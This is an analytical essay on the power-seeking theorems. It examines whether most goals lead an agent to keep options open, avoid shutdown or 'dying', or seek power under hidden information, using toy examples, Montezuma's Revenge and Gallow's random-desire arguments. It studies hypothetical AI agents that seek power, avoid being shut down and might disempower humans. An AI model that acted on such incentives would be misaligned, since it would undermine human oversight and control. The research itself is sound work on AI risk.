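Even with a perfect lamp, the second condition fails if the agent sees the lamp only on reaching the junction. The agent can ignore the lamp, so the menu includes an even chance of x or y. Swapping d with x turns this into an even chance of d or y, which isn't on the menu. This doesn't matter if the agent always chooses the best lottery, because the even chance is never better than both x and y and can be dropped. But if the agent sometimes chooses a worse one, the even chance has to stay, and Theorem A.13 doesn't apply directly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result can hold without it. If the agent's probability of choosing each lottery rises exponentially with that lottery's expected utility, both swaps still reverse its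 choice whenever it favours the dead end, and the two-to-one ratio remains.

The argument does not obviously extend to POMDPs with infinitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli say their general result does not assume a finite environment, but they "do not see how to apply" it to these POMDPs. One obstacle is that a goal over infinitely many outcomes can have infinitely many variants on both sides of the comparison, so "twice as many" no longer has a clear meaning.

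A POMDP with finitely many hidden states but no last step is an intermediate case. Each lottery is still a finite list of numbers, but there are infinitely many policies. Cutting the problem off after many steps is a reasonable approximation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the first fifty carry about 0.5% of the total weight, so ignoring them can change the agent's choice only if two options are almost equally good. Options may be that close under some variants of a goal, so the approximation isn't a proof for the infinite problem.

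### A blind agent with a two-to-one preference

An agent can satisfy every condition of the theorem even if its observations carry no information. One example is an environment with nine states: a start, two rooms and six permanent outcomes. The agent has two actions, left and right, and receives the same observation at every step. Going left from the start takes it to a room where left leads to x1 with probability 0.7 and y1 with probability 0.3, and right leads to x2 or y2 with the same probabilities. Going right from the start takes it to the other room, where both actions lead to x3 with probability 0.7 and y3 with probability 0.3. Only the six outcomes carry utility.

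Because the agent never learns anything, its four possible sequences of actions lead to three final beliefs, two by way of the first room and one by way of the second. The smaller side therefore has a single lottery:

0.7 × x3 + 0.3 × y3

Swapping x3 with x1 and y3 with y1 turns this into one of the larger side's lotteries, and swapping x3 with x2 and y3 with y2 turns it into the other. Each pair of swaps leaves the remaining lottery unchanged and maps the whole menu onto itself, so the larger side contains two copies of the smaller side's lottery. For every goal, at least twice as many variants therefore favour going left as favour going right. If the six utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, there are 720 variants and no ties, and 480 of them favour going left.

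This agent faces the same lotteries whether x or y is picked by chance at the last step or by a hidden bit set beforehand. The difference would matter to an agent that could see the bit, because it could compare x1 with x2 or y1 with y2 before acting. With the hidden bit and independent uniform rewards, the first room's average state POWER is 2/3, while its belief POWER is only about 0.63. The second room scores 1/2 on both measures. Being unable to see the bit reduces the first room's benefit to the agent but doesn't change how many goals favour going there.

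The symmetry still holds because the agent faces the same uncertainty in both rooms. Going left offers two gambles, and going right offers one gamble with the same structure.

### Where the symmetry breaks

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-lever example with the lamp off, because the junction contains no copy of the dead end's option. Both levers give the agent an even chance of x or y, so the junction offers only one lottery, (0, 1/2, 1/2). The dead end offers (1, 0, 0), and no permutation turns that into (0, 1/2, 1/2).

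The goal now affects what most variants favour. Each row in this table covers two variants, because swapping the utilities of x and y makes no difference to a blind agent.

| Utilities to assign | Utility of d | Expected utility of the junction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 10 | 4 | Dead end |
| 10, 8, 0 | 8 | 5 | Dead end |
| 10, 8, 0 | 0 | 9 | Junction |
| 10, 2, 0 | 10 | 1 | Dead end |
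| 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 5 | Junction |
| 10, 2, 0 | 0 | 6 | Junction |

With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the agent prefers the dead end in four of the six variants, but with 10, 2 and 0, it prefers the junction in four. The old proof fails at the swap. If d is worth 10 and x is worth 8, swapping them makes x worth 10, but the agent has only a half chance of getting it. The junction's expected utility rises from 4 to 5 while d's utility falls from 10 to 8, so the agent still prefers the dead end.

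In general, a blind agent prefers the dead end whenever the utility of d is above the average of all the utilities, so the share of variants that favour the dead end equals the share of outcomes with above-average utility.

Having many options is therefore much less informative than it is for an agent that can see the state. Suppose the junction had 500 levers, each leading to a different outcome. If the agent knew which lever led where, the junction would be better for at least 500 times as many variants as the dead end. If the levers are unlabelled and every assignment of outcomes to levers is equally likely, the junction offers a single gamble over 500 outcomes. The dead end is then better in one of every 501 variants of a goal with one excellent outcome and 500 worthless ones, but in 500 of every 501 variants of a goal with one terrible outcome and 500 equally good ones.

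A partly reliable lamp falls in between. The theorem's guarantee disappears as soon as q drops below 1, because every lottery at the junction then includes some chance of the wrong outcome. But the number of goals that favour the junction doesn't drop suddenly. We can rescale a goal so that its worst outcome is worth 0, its best is worth 1, and the remaining one is worth m. The dead end is better if d is the best outcome, and the junction is better if d is the worst. If d is worth m, following the lamp at the junction gives an expected utility of q. Four of the six variants therefore favour the junction if q is greater than m, and four favour the dead end if q is less than m.

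With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, m is 0.8, so most variants favour the junction only if the lamp is right more than 80% of the time. With utilities of 10, 2 and 0, most variants favour it even with the lamp off. If the three utilities are independent uniform draws, the junction is optimal with probability 1/3 + q/3. The junction's belief POWER has the same formula, but this is again a coincidence of uniform rewards.

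These results assume an agent that correctly predicts how limited its future knowledge will be. QMDP, a planning method that assumes all uncertainty disappears after the next step, values the blind junction at the larger of x and y. For any goal with three different utilities, it enters the junction in four of the six variants. A planner that overestimates its future knowledge can therefore keep the tendency to enter the junction, which a correct planner loses. The theorem applies to the lotteries the planner treats as available, which here differ from the ones it can actually choose.

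### Power as a set of lotteries

If the theorems are about lotteries, then power could mean having access to more lotteries. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* develops this idea for finite decision trees, which consist of an agent's choices, chance events, and final outcomes. A finite POMDP unfolds into such a tree, with each observation as a chance branch whose probability comes from the agent's belief. The results therefore also cover agents that observe only part of the state.

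The theorems concern a "random agent", which maximises expected utility for a randomly drawn goal and breaks ties at random. The distribution of goals must make all permuted variants of a goal equally likely, must not rule out any region of possible goals, and must give zero probability to complete indifference among the outcomes. The results hold for any distribution that meets these conditions, whether its goals tend to be easy or hard to satisfy.

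The paper defines three main ways in which one position can have more power than another, and a fourth that combines two of them.

| Relation | The stronger position's lotteries | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Include all the weaker position's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Interiority | Surround the weaker position's lotteries on every side | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
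| Permuted inclusion | Include a relabelled version of the weaker position's lotteries and at least one more | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| Permuted interiority | Surround a relabelled version of the weaker position's lotteries on every side | More likely to choose the stronger position |

Inclusion works because an agent with the larger menu can still choose any lottery from the smaller one, so the larger menu is never worse. Under some goals, one of the extra lotteries is strictly better than anything in the smaller menu. But under many goals the two menus may be equally good, so the agent isn't certain to choose the larger one.

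Interiority removes the indifference. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, while another lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of one half and leaves the other two at a quarter each. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the fixed gamble is worth 6 and the adjustable one is worth 7. The adjustable position is worth more under every goal that doesn't value all three outcomes equally, because the agent can move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent with such a goal would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Under plain inclusion, it might not accept even a small risk.

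Both relations are hard to satisfy, because real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. The dead end and the junction lead to different outcomes, so neither relation ranks them even with the lamp on. Permuted inclusion does rank them, because relabelling d as x makes the dead end's single lottery one of the many that the junction offers. With the lamp off, no relabelling produces such an inclusion, and none of the four relations ranks the two positions.

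Because agents in these trees can randomise, hidden information affects the two sides differently, which Theorem A.13 doesn't show. Suppose the smaller side offers only an even gamble on two outcomes, while the larger side lets the agent choose freely between two others. No deterministic choice on the larger side copies this gamble exactly, but an agent there can produce the same kind of gamble by flipping a coin. Permuted inclusion therefore applies, so most goals still can't favour the smaller side despite its hidden information. Hidden information on the larger side can make this guarantee fail, because an agent can turn a free choice into a gamble by ignoring what it knows but can't turn a gamble back into a free choice.

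Under permuted inclusion, a position can offer strictly more lotteries than another, after relabelling, without being better for more goals. In a counterexample with three outcomes, going up gives the agent the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down is more powerful by permuted inclusion.

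The third outcome has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does, so the agent's choice affects only the probabilities of the other two. The agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second. With random goals, these two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery below makes going down more attractive only to agents that already preferred it.

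This matters for POMDPs because adding a sensor or a lever can enlarge an agent's set of lotteries in this way. At least some of the added lotteries must be preferred under goals that would otherwise favour the other side, so counting them isn't enough. Permuted interiority guarantees that some are, because the agent can improve on the relabelled lotteries in every direction.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares two kinds of influence to prove that no such definition can rank every pair of positions. One position lets the agent eliminate one of three outcomes and have an even chance of the other two. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, eliminating the bad one is worth 1 and boosting a good one 4/5. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0,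 eliminating a bad one is worth 1/2 and boosting the good one 3/5.

An agent that is easy to please therefore prefers the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the power to pursue the best. This difference explains why the blind two-lever example gives opposite results for different goals. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, most outcomes are good, and the junction's gamble risks the bad one. With 10, 2 and 0, most outcomes are poor, and the gamble offers a better chance of the good one. We can't say which choice most goals favour without knowing something about how the utilities are spaced, as well as their labels.

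### From counting goals to predicting agents

Even where the symmetry holds, one can still object that a count of variants doesn't directly predict behaviour. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe requires much more than the claim that power is useful for many goals. Agents would also have to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for most people's goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

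Thorstad argues that even if many variants of an agent's values favour staying on, it doesn't follow that an agent with shutdown-seeking values could easily have had one of them if its training had gone slightly differently. That inference is the natural way to connect the count with behaviour. Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100 has a permuted variant who values them the other way round, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have been that variant. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of variants that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

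Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about how people build an AI system, so we can't use them to predict what will happen when designers choose its rewards with some care. At most, they show that the designers need to use some judgment. Choosing good rewards may be too difficult, but that claim needs a separate argument.

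These objections seem right about what the theorems can establish alone. The best reply is that the theorems' defenders can treat the count as a description of ignorance, without assuming that goals are drawn at random. If we don't know which goal an agent has learned, and have no reason to expect its utilities to favor one outcome over another, then the variants deserve similar weight. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes this approach and treats the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise. It adds that precise odds may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming.

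The reply is more convincing if the count includes only goals that training could plausibly produce. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem allows this restriction, because it only requires the permutations to stay within a chosen set of goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the same gap by studying how training affects power-seeking incentives. Training may determine how an agent values familiar outcomes but not how it values new ones. Permuting only the values of new outcomes is much easier to defend than permuting the values of all outcomes, which could swap the values of helping someone and robbing them.

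However, a restricted count can give a different answer, especially when the state is hidden. Suppose training ensures that y is worth 0 but leaves open whether d is worth 10 and x is worth 8, or the reverse. With the lamp on, the dead end is better in one of the two remaining variants and the junction is better in the other, so the original two-to-one preference disappears. With the lamp off, the junction is worth 4 when d is worth 10, and 5 when d is worth 8, so the dead end is better in both variants. If the open values are 10 and 2 instead, the variants split evenly whether the lamp is on or off. To predict what this agent will do, we need to know what its training left open, how far apart the remaining utilities are, and what the agent can see when it chooses.

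## Does it matter whether goals concern hidden states, observations or histories?

It matters because, in the same environment, an overwhelming majority of goals, a modest majority or no majority can favour keeping options open, depending on whether the goals concern hidden states, observations or histories. The theorems count the permuted variants of a goal, so the count depends on which outcomes are treated as distinct. In a POMDP, observations and states differ, so "most goals" has no definite meaning until we choose a domain, the set of things that a goal assigns utilities to.

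### Four domains

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an agent's situation without giving it a goal. It removes the reward function and discount factor from a POMDP and adds the agent's own internal states. A goal can then concern different parts of the model. Four domains are useful for comparing the theorems:

- **Hidden states:** how the world ends up, whether or not the agent can see it.
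- **Final observations:** what the agent sees at the last step.
- **Observation histories:** everything the agent sees, in order.
- **Action-observation histories:** everything the agent sees and does, in order.

For a cleaning robot, these could be a clean floor, a final camera image of a clean floor, the full camera video, and that video plus a record of every motor command.

So far, the goals in the two-lever example have concerned the states d, x and y. Suppose the lamp is on and x and y look alike, while d looks different. An agent with a goal about states can still read the lamp and choose between x and y, so the two-to-one majority remains. But a goal about final observations can't give x and y different utilities. It covers only two outcomes, the view from d and the view from x or y, so half of the variants favour each door. The agent has the same options and knowledge in both cases.

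### The pixel-flipping environment

Alex Turner, the first author of both papers on the theorems, compares these domains in a toy environment. An agent sees a black-and-white image through a webcam and chooses one pixel to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, the image freezes for the remaining 49 steps, which Turner calls dying. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can keep changing the image.

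Suppose the image has four pixels, all black at the start. Flipping pixel 1 leads to only one observation history. Flipping pixel 2 leaves 49 more choices among four pixels, and each sequence of choices produces a different series of images. The number of histories is therefore

4^49 ≈ 3 × 10^29

This environment is deterministic, so the agent can bring about any of these histories with certainty, and the swapping argument used for the two levers applies here too. For every goal over observation histories, at least 4^49 times as many of its variants favour pixel 2 as favour pixel 1. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the minimum ratio is 10,000^49, or 10^196.

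The ratio is much smaller if goals concern only the final image. Turner models this case as an MDP in which the agent also sees the step number and whether the image has frozen, and in which the last observation is permanent. An agent that maximises average reward over an infinite future then cares only about that last observation. Turner counts 16 final images for an agent that keeps control, one for each pattern of four pixels. However, an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step can reach only eight of them, because 50 flips from an all-black image always leave an even number of white pixels. With eight reachable final images against one frozen image, eight in nine variants favour pixel 2. The figure would be 16 in 17 if the agent could also leave the image unchanged.

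With the larger image, an agent that keeps control can reach about 10^133 final images, compared with 10^196 histories. There are more histories because flipping the same fifty pixels in a different order changes the history but not the final image.

The preference disappears when goals concern action-observation histories. After the image freezes, the agent can still choose pixels, though its choices have no visible effect. Each sequence of choices counts as a separate outcome, so each first move leaves 4^49 possible outcomes. Swapping the two sets of outcomes pairs every variant that favours pixel 1 with one that favours pixel 2, so the variants split evenly.

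| What the goal concerns | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Variants that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 8 | 8 in 9 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4^49 | Almost all |
| Action-observation history | 4^49 | 4^49 | Half |

Turner concludes that convergence is strong for goals over observation histories, moderate for goals based on states, and absent for goals over action-observation histories. State-based goals are in the middle because a reward function assigns only one number to each state, and the value of a history is a discounted sum or an average of those numbers. A goal over histories, by contrast, can assign any utility to each history, however similar two histories are. An agent with a typical goal over action-observation histories has no reason to prefer one kind of move to another, and Turner expects its behaviour to look like random twitching.

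This ranking holds in the pixel environment but not in every environment. When x and y look alike in the two-lever example, goals about states favour the junction by two to one, while goals about observation histories split evenly. Turner's state-based case assumes the agent sees the state, so two different states never look the same.

Turner also suggests that giving a random goal over observation histories to an ideal planner might be far more dangerous than giving a random reward function to an optimal reinforcement learner. The ratios exaggerate how much the agent's likely behaviour changes. With four pixels, the share of variants that avoid freezing rises from 89% to almost 100%, and with the larger image it is almost 100% in both cases. It's also unclear why an agent would have a random goal over histories, since nearly all such goals are arbitrary lists of numbers far too long to write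 down.

### Reversible environments

Goals about states can behave like goals about action histories if the state records everything the agent has done. Turner points out that this happens in a fully observed environment with reversible dynamics, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The agent then has the same number of possible final states after every first move, so instrumental convergence disappears.

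Turner's argument works only if the present state reveals both the previous state and the action that the agent took there. Being able to undo every action doesn't guarantee this. The agent can undo any pixel flip by repeating it, but flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image doesn't reveal which pixel the agent flipped last.

Hiding part of such a state can restore convergence. Suppose the computer that runs the pixel environment saves every choice to a disk, including choices made after the image freezes. If goals concern the whole state, there are 4^49 possible final states whether or not the image freezes, so the variants split evenly. But the webcam doesn't show the disk, so all 4^49 action sequences after a freeze produce the same observation history. Goals over observation histories therefore favour pixel 2 again, by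 4^49 to one.

The agent's ignorance doesn't cause this change, because the agent knows what each choice will write to the disk even though it never sees the result. An agent with a goal about the disk can therefore still choose among all 4^49 records on either side. Convergence returns only for goals that don't depend on what is on the disk.

### Random observations

These counts are simple because the agent can predict everything it will see. Turner notes that if observations are random, whether the theorems apply depends on the details. To see the difficulty, suppose that in the two-lever example a fair coin set the bit, and the lamp is always right but the agent can see it only from inside the junction.

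For goals about states, the junction keeps its two-to-one majority if the agent always chooses the best option. Goals about observation histories differ because each history through the junction includes the lamp's reading, which the agent can't choose. There is one history through the dead end and four through the junction, one for each combination of reading and outcome. Every plan for the junction gives equal chances of a history with a 0 and a history with a 1. No plan makes a single history certain, as the dead end does, so the junction has no copy of the dead end's option and the theorem gives no guarantee.

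The junction is still better for most variants, but the size of the majority depends on the goal. A goal with five different utilities has 120 variants. If the utilities are 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the junction is better in 96 of them. If they are 10, 9.5, 8, 1 and 0, it is better in only 64. When most histories are good, the agent has less to gain from the junction's extra options and more to lose if the lamp shows the wrong reading.

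Turner also expects no interesting convergence for goals over action-observation histories in random environments, but doesn't prove this. In the two-lever example, the even split disappears, although neither door is preferred in general. If the dead end has two buttons that both open its only exit, the agent has two actions in every room, and there are two action-observation histories through the dead end and four through the junction. If one history is worth 1 and the others 0, the goal has six variants. The dead end is better in two of them and the junction in four, because even a half chance of the good history is better than none. If two histories are worth 0 and the other four are worth 1, there are 15 variants. The dead end is better in two, the junction is better in one, and the agent is indifferent in 12.

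### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

The most detailed application of these ideas to a game uses goals about the final observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will tend to leave the first room.

Whether most goals favour a move can depend on whether those goals concern actions or consequences. Suppose an agent starts a game beside a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If a goal assigns rewards only to these first actions, at least four times as many of its variants favour one of the other actions as favour going down. But if the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder, most goals about later states favour going down, because that keeps more of the game within reach.

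For the main analysis, a goal assigns a number to every screen that the agent could see at step 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli divide these screens into two groups. The "leave" screens are those that the agent can see at that step only if it has left the first room. All other reachable screens are "stay" screens. The game is deterministic, so an agent that plans perfectly can bring about whichever screen it values most. The strength of the tendency is then

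n = number of "leave" screens ÷ number of "stay" screens, rounded down

and for every goal, at least n times as many variants make the agent leave as make it stay. The proof matches the whole set of "stay" screens with n separate sets of "leave" screens of the same size, which meets the conditions of the theorem on lotteries. If there were 1,000 "stay" screens and 50,500 "leave" screens, for example, n would be 50.

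The final screen doesn't always show whether the agent left the first room. The agent could leave, come back and wait there until step 1,000, and the screen might look as if it had never left. Turner and Tadepalli count such a screen as a "stay" screen. This makes the result conservative, because some agents that end on one have left the room. A goal over observation histories could distinguish leaving and returning from never leaving.

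Turner and Tadepalli describe their analysis as semi-formal. They prove the result for any n, but they don't count the screens. They argue, very plausibly, that leaving must make far more screens available because the agent can then see other rooms and end up with more combinations of points and items.

The choice of goals has a large effect here too. Designers rarely give each screen its own reward, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider goals that give each of the four kinds of item a fixed value. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while an agent that leaves can get a sword, a torch or an amulet. Four different positive values can be assigned to the items in 24 ways, and the key is worth the most in only six of them, so the guaranteed ratio in favour of leaving is now three to one, however many screens there are.

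All of this assumes an agent that can reach the outcomes it values. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't do this in Montezuma's Revenge. In published experiments, it scored zero and never picked up the first key, which it needs to leave the room. The other items are outside the room, so DQN would receive zero reward throughout training and learn the same behaviour whatever the items were worth. This means it isn't retargetable in the required sense. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from the published scores rather than from new experiments. They think Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that is much better at exploring, probably is retargetable in this sense. The relevant set of outcomes therefore depends on what the training process can discover, as well as on what the game allows.

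### Can a change of encoding make all options equal?

If convergence depends on which outcomes count as different, a critic could try to remove it by describing the environment differently. Turner quotes an objection of this kind in *MDPs are not subjective*. Suppose a student describes every action in a blog that no one reads, and we include the blog in the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. The possible futures form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all states have equal POWER.

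If the dead end in the two-lever example has two buttons and a log records which one the agent presses, outcome d becomes two outcomes with independent rewards. The dead end's POWER then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which equals the junction's POWER when the lamp is on, even though both buttons open the same door.

But adding the log has this effect only because it introduces goals that depend on the log. An agent that cares only about d, x and y will behave exactly as before, and if we permute only those three utilities, the junction keeps its majority. The objection therefore shows that the count depends on the choice of domain, but not that the original goals have stopped favouring the junction.

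To make the options equal, the log also has to keep recording the agent's choices after they stop having any other effect. A security camera wouldn't be enough, because if someone destroys the robot that the agent controls, the camera films the same empty room whatever the agent chooses next.

A second version of the objection increases the number of outcomes on one side only. A critic could say that the single "game over" state in Pac-Man is really an enormous number of states that look alike to us, so most goals would favour dying. Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a similar problem, but its extra states come from changing the environment rather than redescribing it.

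Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that we aren't free to choose the description. A trained agent receives observations and sends out actions in particular formats, and these formats, together with the environment's dynamics, determine the MDP. How many different inputs the agent can receive for the "game over" screen is therefore a question of fact, and in Pac-Man the number is one, not "5 googolplex". Turner accepts that if the agent did receive that many different inputs, and its reward could depend on them, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

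This is a good answer for an agent that already exists and sees the whole state, but it is less helpful for predicting how a future system will behave, because its designers haven't chosen the formats yet. Some realistic formats also include a log. For example, a chatbot might receive the whole conversation so far, including its own messages. If it can keep writing after the customer has left, every sequence of messages produces a different conversation, and arbitrary goals over conversations don't favour any particular kind of message. A chatbot trained to make money for a company might still have a use for power, because that goal concerns the company's bank account and not the exact wording of the conversation.

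Turner suggests in a footnote that the same reply works for POMDPs. It does seem to work for goals about observations, since the input format determines which observations the agent can tell apart. But the input format doesn't determine how finely to divide the hidden states. Two "game over" states might produce the same screen while differing in the computer's memory, or in the position of a single atom. We can't tell from the agent's inputs whether its goal should treat these states as different outcomes. For goals about hidden states, we also need to know which differences in the world the agent cares about.

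## When does uncertainty weaken the pull towards open options?

Uncertainty weakens the pull towards open options when it lasts until the agent has to choose and the alternatives are more predictable. If the agent can't tell several states apart, it has to act the same way in all of them, so it loses options that exist in each. If an option's outcome is uncertain, its value is an average of good and bad results, which is seldom the highest value available. These two effects often occur together, but they reduce the number of goals that favour a choice by different amounts.

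### Merging and averaging

When the lamp is off in the two-lever example, the agent can't distinguish two states, one for each value of the bit. An agent that can see the bit has four rules to choose from, but a blind agent has only two, one for each lever. With ten hidden states, the sighted agent has 1,024 rules and the blind agent still has two. Both x and y are still reachable in every state, but the blind agent has no rule that gets x in all of them.

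Averaging would occur even if the agent had nothing to choose. Suppose the junction had a single lever that led to x or y with equal probability. This gamble is worth (x + y)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two. A very good or very bad outcome changes the gamble's value by only half as much as it would change the value of a sure thing. The gamble's value therefore tends to fall in the middle, so the gamble is rarely the best option.

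### A second dead end

The effect of averaging is easy to miss when there is one dead end. If rewards are independent and uniform, the junction is optimal for a fraction 1/3 + q/3 of goals, where q is the lamp's accuracy. For a blind agent (q = 1/2), this fraction is one half, so goals split evenly between the two doors.

Now add a third door, which leads to a second dead end with an outcome e. Its reward is another independent uniform draw. Call the larger of x and y M and the smaller m. An agent that follows the lamp can expect

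V = qM + (1 − q)m

at the junction. Each dead end is worth less than V with probability V, so both are worth less with probability V². The share of goals for which the junction is best is therefore the average of V²:

q² × average of M² + 2q(1 − q) × average of Mm + (1 − q)² × average of m²

All three averages are easy to find. M is below t with probability t², so M² is itself uniform between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. Mm is just xy, which averages 1/4. And M² + m² is the same as x² + y², which averages 2/3, so m² averages 1/6. Putting these in gives

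q²/2 + q(1 − q)/2 + (1 − q)²/6 = (1 + q + q²)/6

An agent that sees the bit prefers the junction for 1/2 of goals. A blind agent prefers it for 7/24, or about 29%, which is less than the even share of 1/3 for three doors. If the lamp is right with probability q, the junction gets an even share when q² + q = 1, which gives q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Below that accuracy, the agent is more likely to choose each dead end than the junction.

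Merging and averaging each account for part of the drop. If the junction had one lever that always led to x, the agent would have lost an option but would face no gamble, and the junction would be best for 1/3 of goals, which is an even share. Losing the choice therefore lowers the junction's share only to 1/3, and averaging lowers it further to 7/24.

Adding levers makes the junction optimal for fewer goals if the agent is blind. If k unlabelled levers lead to k different outcomes, and every arrangement is equally likely, the junction is worth the average of k uniform draws, which has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(12k). The chance that it beats both dead ends is the square of its value, which averages 1/4 + 1/(12k). With ten levers, the junction is best for about 26% of goals if the agent is blind and 83% if it knows which lever is which. Adding dead ends also lowers the blind agent's share.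 With three dead ends and two levers, the junction is best for 3/16 of goals, less than the 1/4 it would have if all four options were equally likely to be best.

### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) proves a more general version of the averaging effect. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices those desires are likely to make rational. A desire function assigns a number to each "world", a complete way things could turn out, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value.

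Gallow calls the desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy them equally well. Call this common average μ.
- For each world, values above μ are as likely as values the same distance below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much Sia values the others.

Independent uniform rewards meet all three conditions. Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. The proof subtracts μ from every world's value and writes the difference between the two expected utilities as a weighted sum of these shifted values. The shifted values are independent and symmetric around zero, so the sum is also symmetric around zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. In the example, the blind junction beats any single dead end for exactly half of goals.

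A tie in every pairwise contest doesn't mean an equal chance of coming first. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected utility of an act then also follows a bell curve, whose width is proportional to

√(sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds the act could lead to)

This figure is 1 for a sure thing, about 0.71 for an even gamble on two worlds, and 0.5 for an even gamble on four. Gallow describes an act with a higher figure as leaving less to chance. All the curves have the same centre, so an act with a wider curve is more likely to have the highest value, and also the lowest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. If the rewards for the doors are drawn from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, the blind junction is best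 for about 30% of goals and each dead end for about 35%.

The proof requires that no two acts can result in the same world, which makes the acts' expected utilities independent. Gallow calls such decisions "grand world" decisions, and argues that real decisions are like this because a complete description of the world includes what the agent did. The three doors meet the requirement because they lead to different outcomes. If the two dead ends led to x and y instead, the blind junction would never be strictly better than both dead ends, whatever the goal.

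Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision among n acts, each act has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. An act has an even chance of beating each rival, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the next. With three acts the limit is 25%, and the chance of choosing the blind junction approaches this limit as the number of unlabelled levers grows. A gamble on a huge number of outcomes is almost always worth about the average, so it is chosen only when both dead ends are below average.

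These effects are small. Gallow counts any probability above 1/N as a bias towards an act, where N is the number of available acts. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they're still very unlikely to say either.

### Why the two biases compete

Gallow finds a second bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent called Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. With ten prizes, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it (a resolute chooser) will probably wait. An agent that predicts what it will want at each later step (a sophisticated chooser) will probably wait too, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and the first is better only one time in ten.

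This is the same pull towards open options as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. But an act that leads to more choices often leads to less predictable results. In a forum discussion of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter proposed an environment in which an agent could acquire technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that more plans begin by seeking power, which favours that first step, but that each of them tends to leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow wrote, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

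In a variant of the two-lever example, either the number of options or their unpredictability can have the larger effect. The left lever leads to x1 or y1 with equal probability, and the right lever to x2 or y2. A blind agent now has two different gambles to choose between, so uncertainty averages the outcomes of each lever without merging the levers into one option. With the two dead ends and uniform rewards, the junction is best for 49/120 of goals (about 41%). This is less than the 50% it would get if both levers had certain outcomes, but more than an even share of one third, so the number of options has the larger effect here. If each lever leads to one of six equally likely outcomes instead of two, the junction's share falls to about 33.1%, just below an even share. With still more outcomes per lever, it approaches 25%.

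Gallow warns against treating a bias towards more choices as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 risk of death. If Sia plays and survives, the same choice comes up again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is biased towards playing, even though Sia may die and have no choices left. This result depends heavily on the assumption that worlds in which Sia dies are, on average, as desirable to Sia as any others.

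The same distinction complicates forecasts about people. One commenter asked whether an agent that prefers predictable futures would want to eliminate other agents. Gallow answered that trying to eliminate them may have very unpredictable results, because the outcome depends on how people respond, and that a world without other agents may also offer fewer choices. Thorstad uses this argument to question whether keeping options open would require disempowering humans.

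### What the random sampling leaves out

The argument relies heavily on the claim that values are symmetric around their average. Suppose we square every reward in the example with two dead ends, so that good outcomes become rarer. Each dead end now falls below a value V with probability √V, so both do with probability V. The junction's share of goals is therefore the average of V, which is (1 + 2q)/6. This share is still 1/2 for an agent that sees the bit, but exactly 1/3 for a blind one, so the junction never gets less than an even share. Taking the square root of every reward instead makes most outcomes good, and the blind junction's share drops to about 27%.

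The extreme case is a goal with one good outcome and three worthless ones. The blind junction is best in two of the four permuted variants, because a 50% chance of the good outcome is better than none. Gallow's conclusion about chance is therefore weaker than the theorems about permuted variants, which hold for every goal when their symmetry conditions are met.

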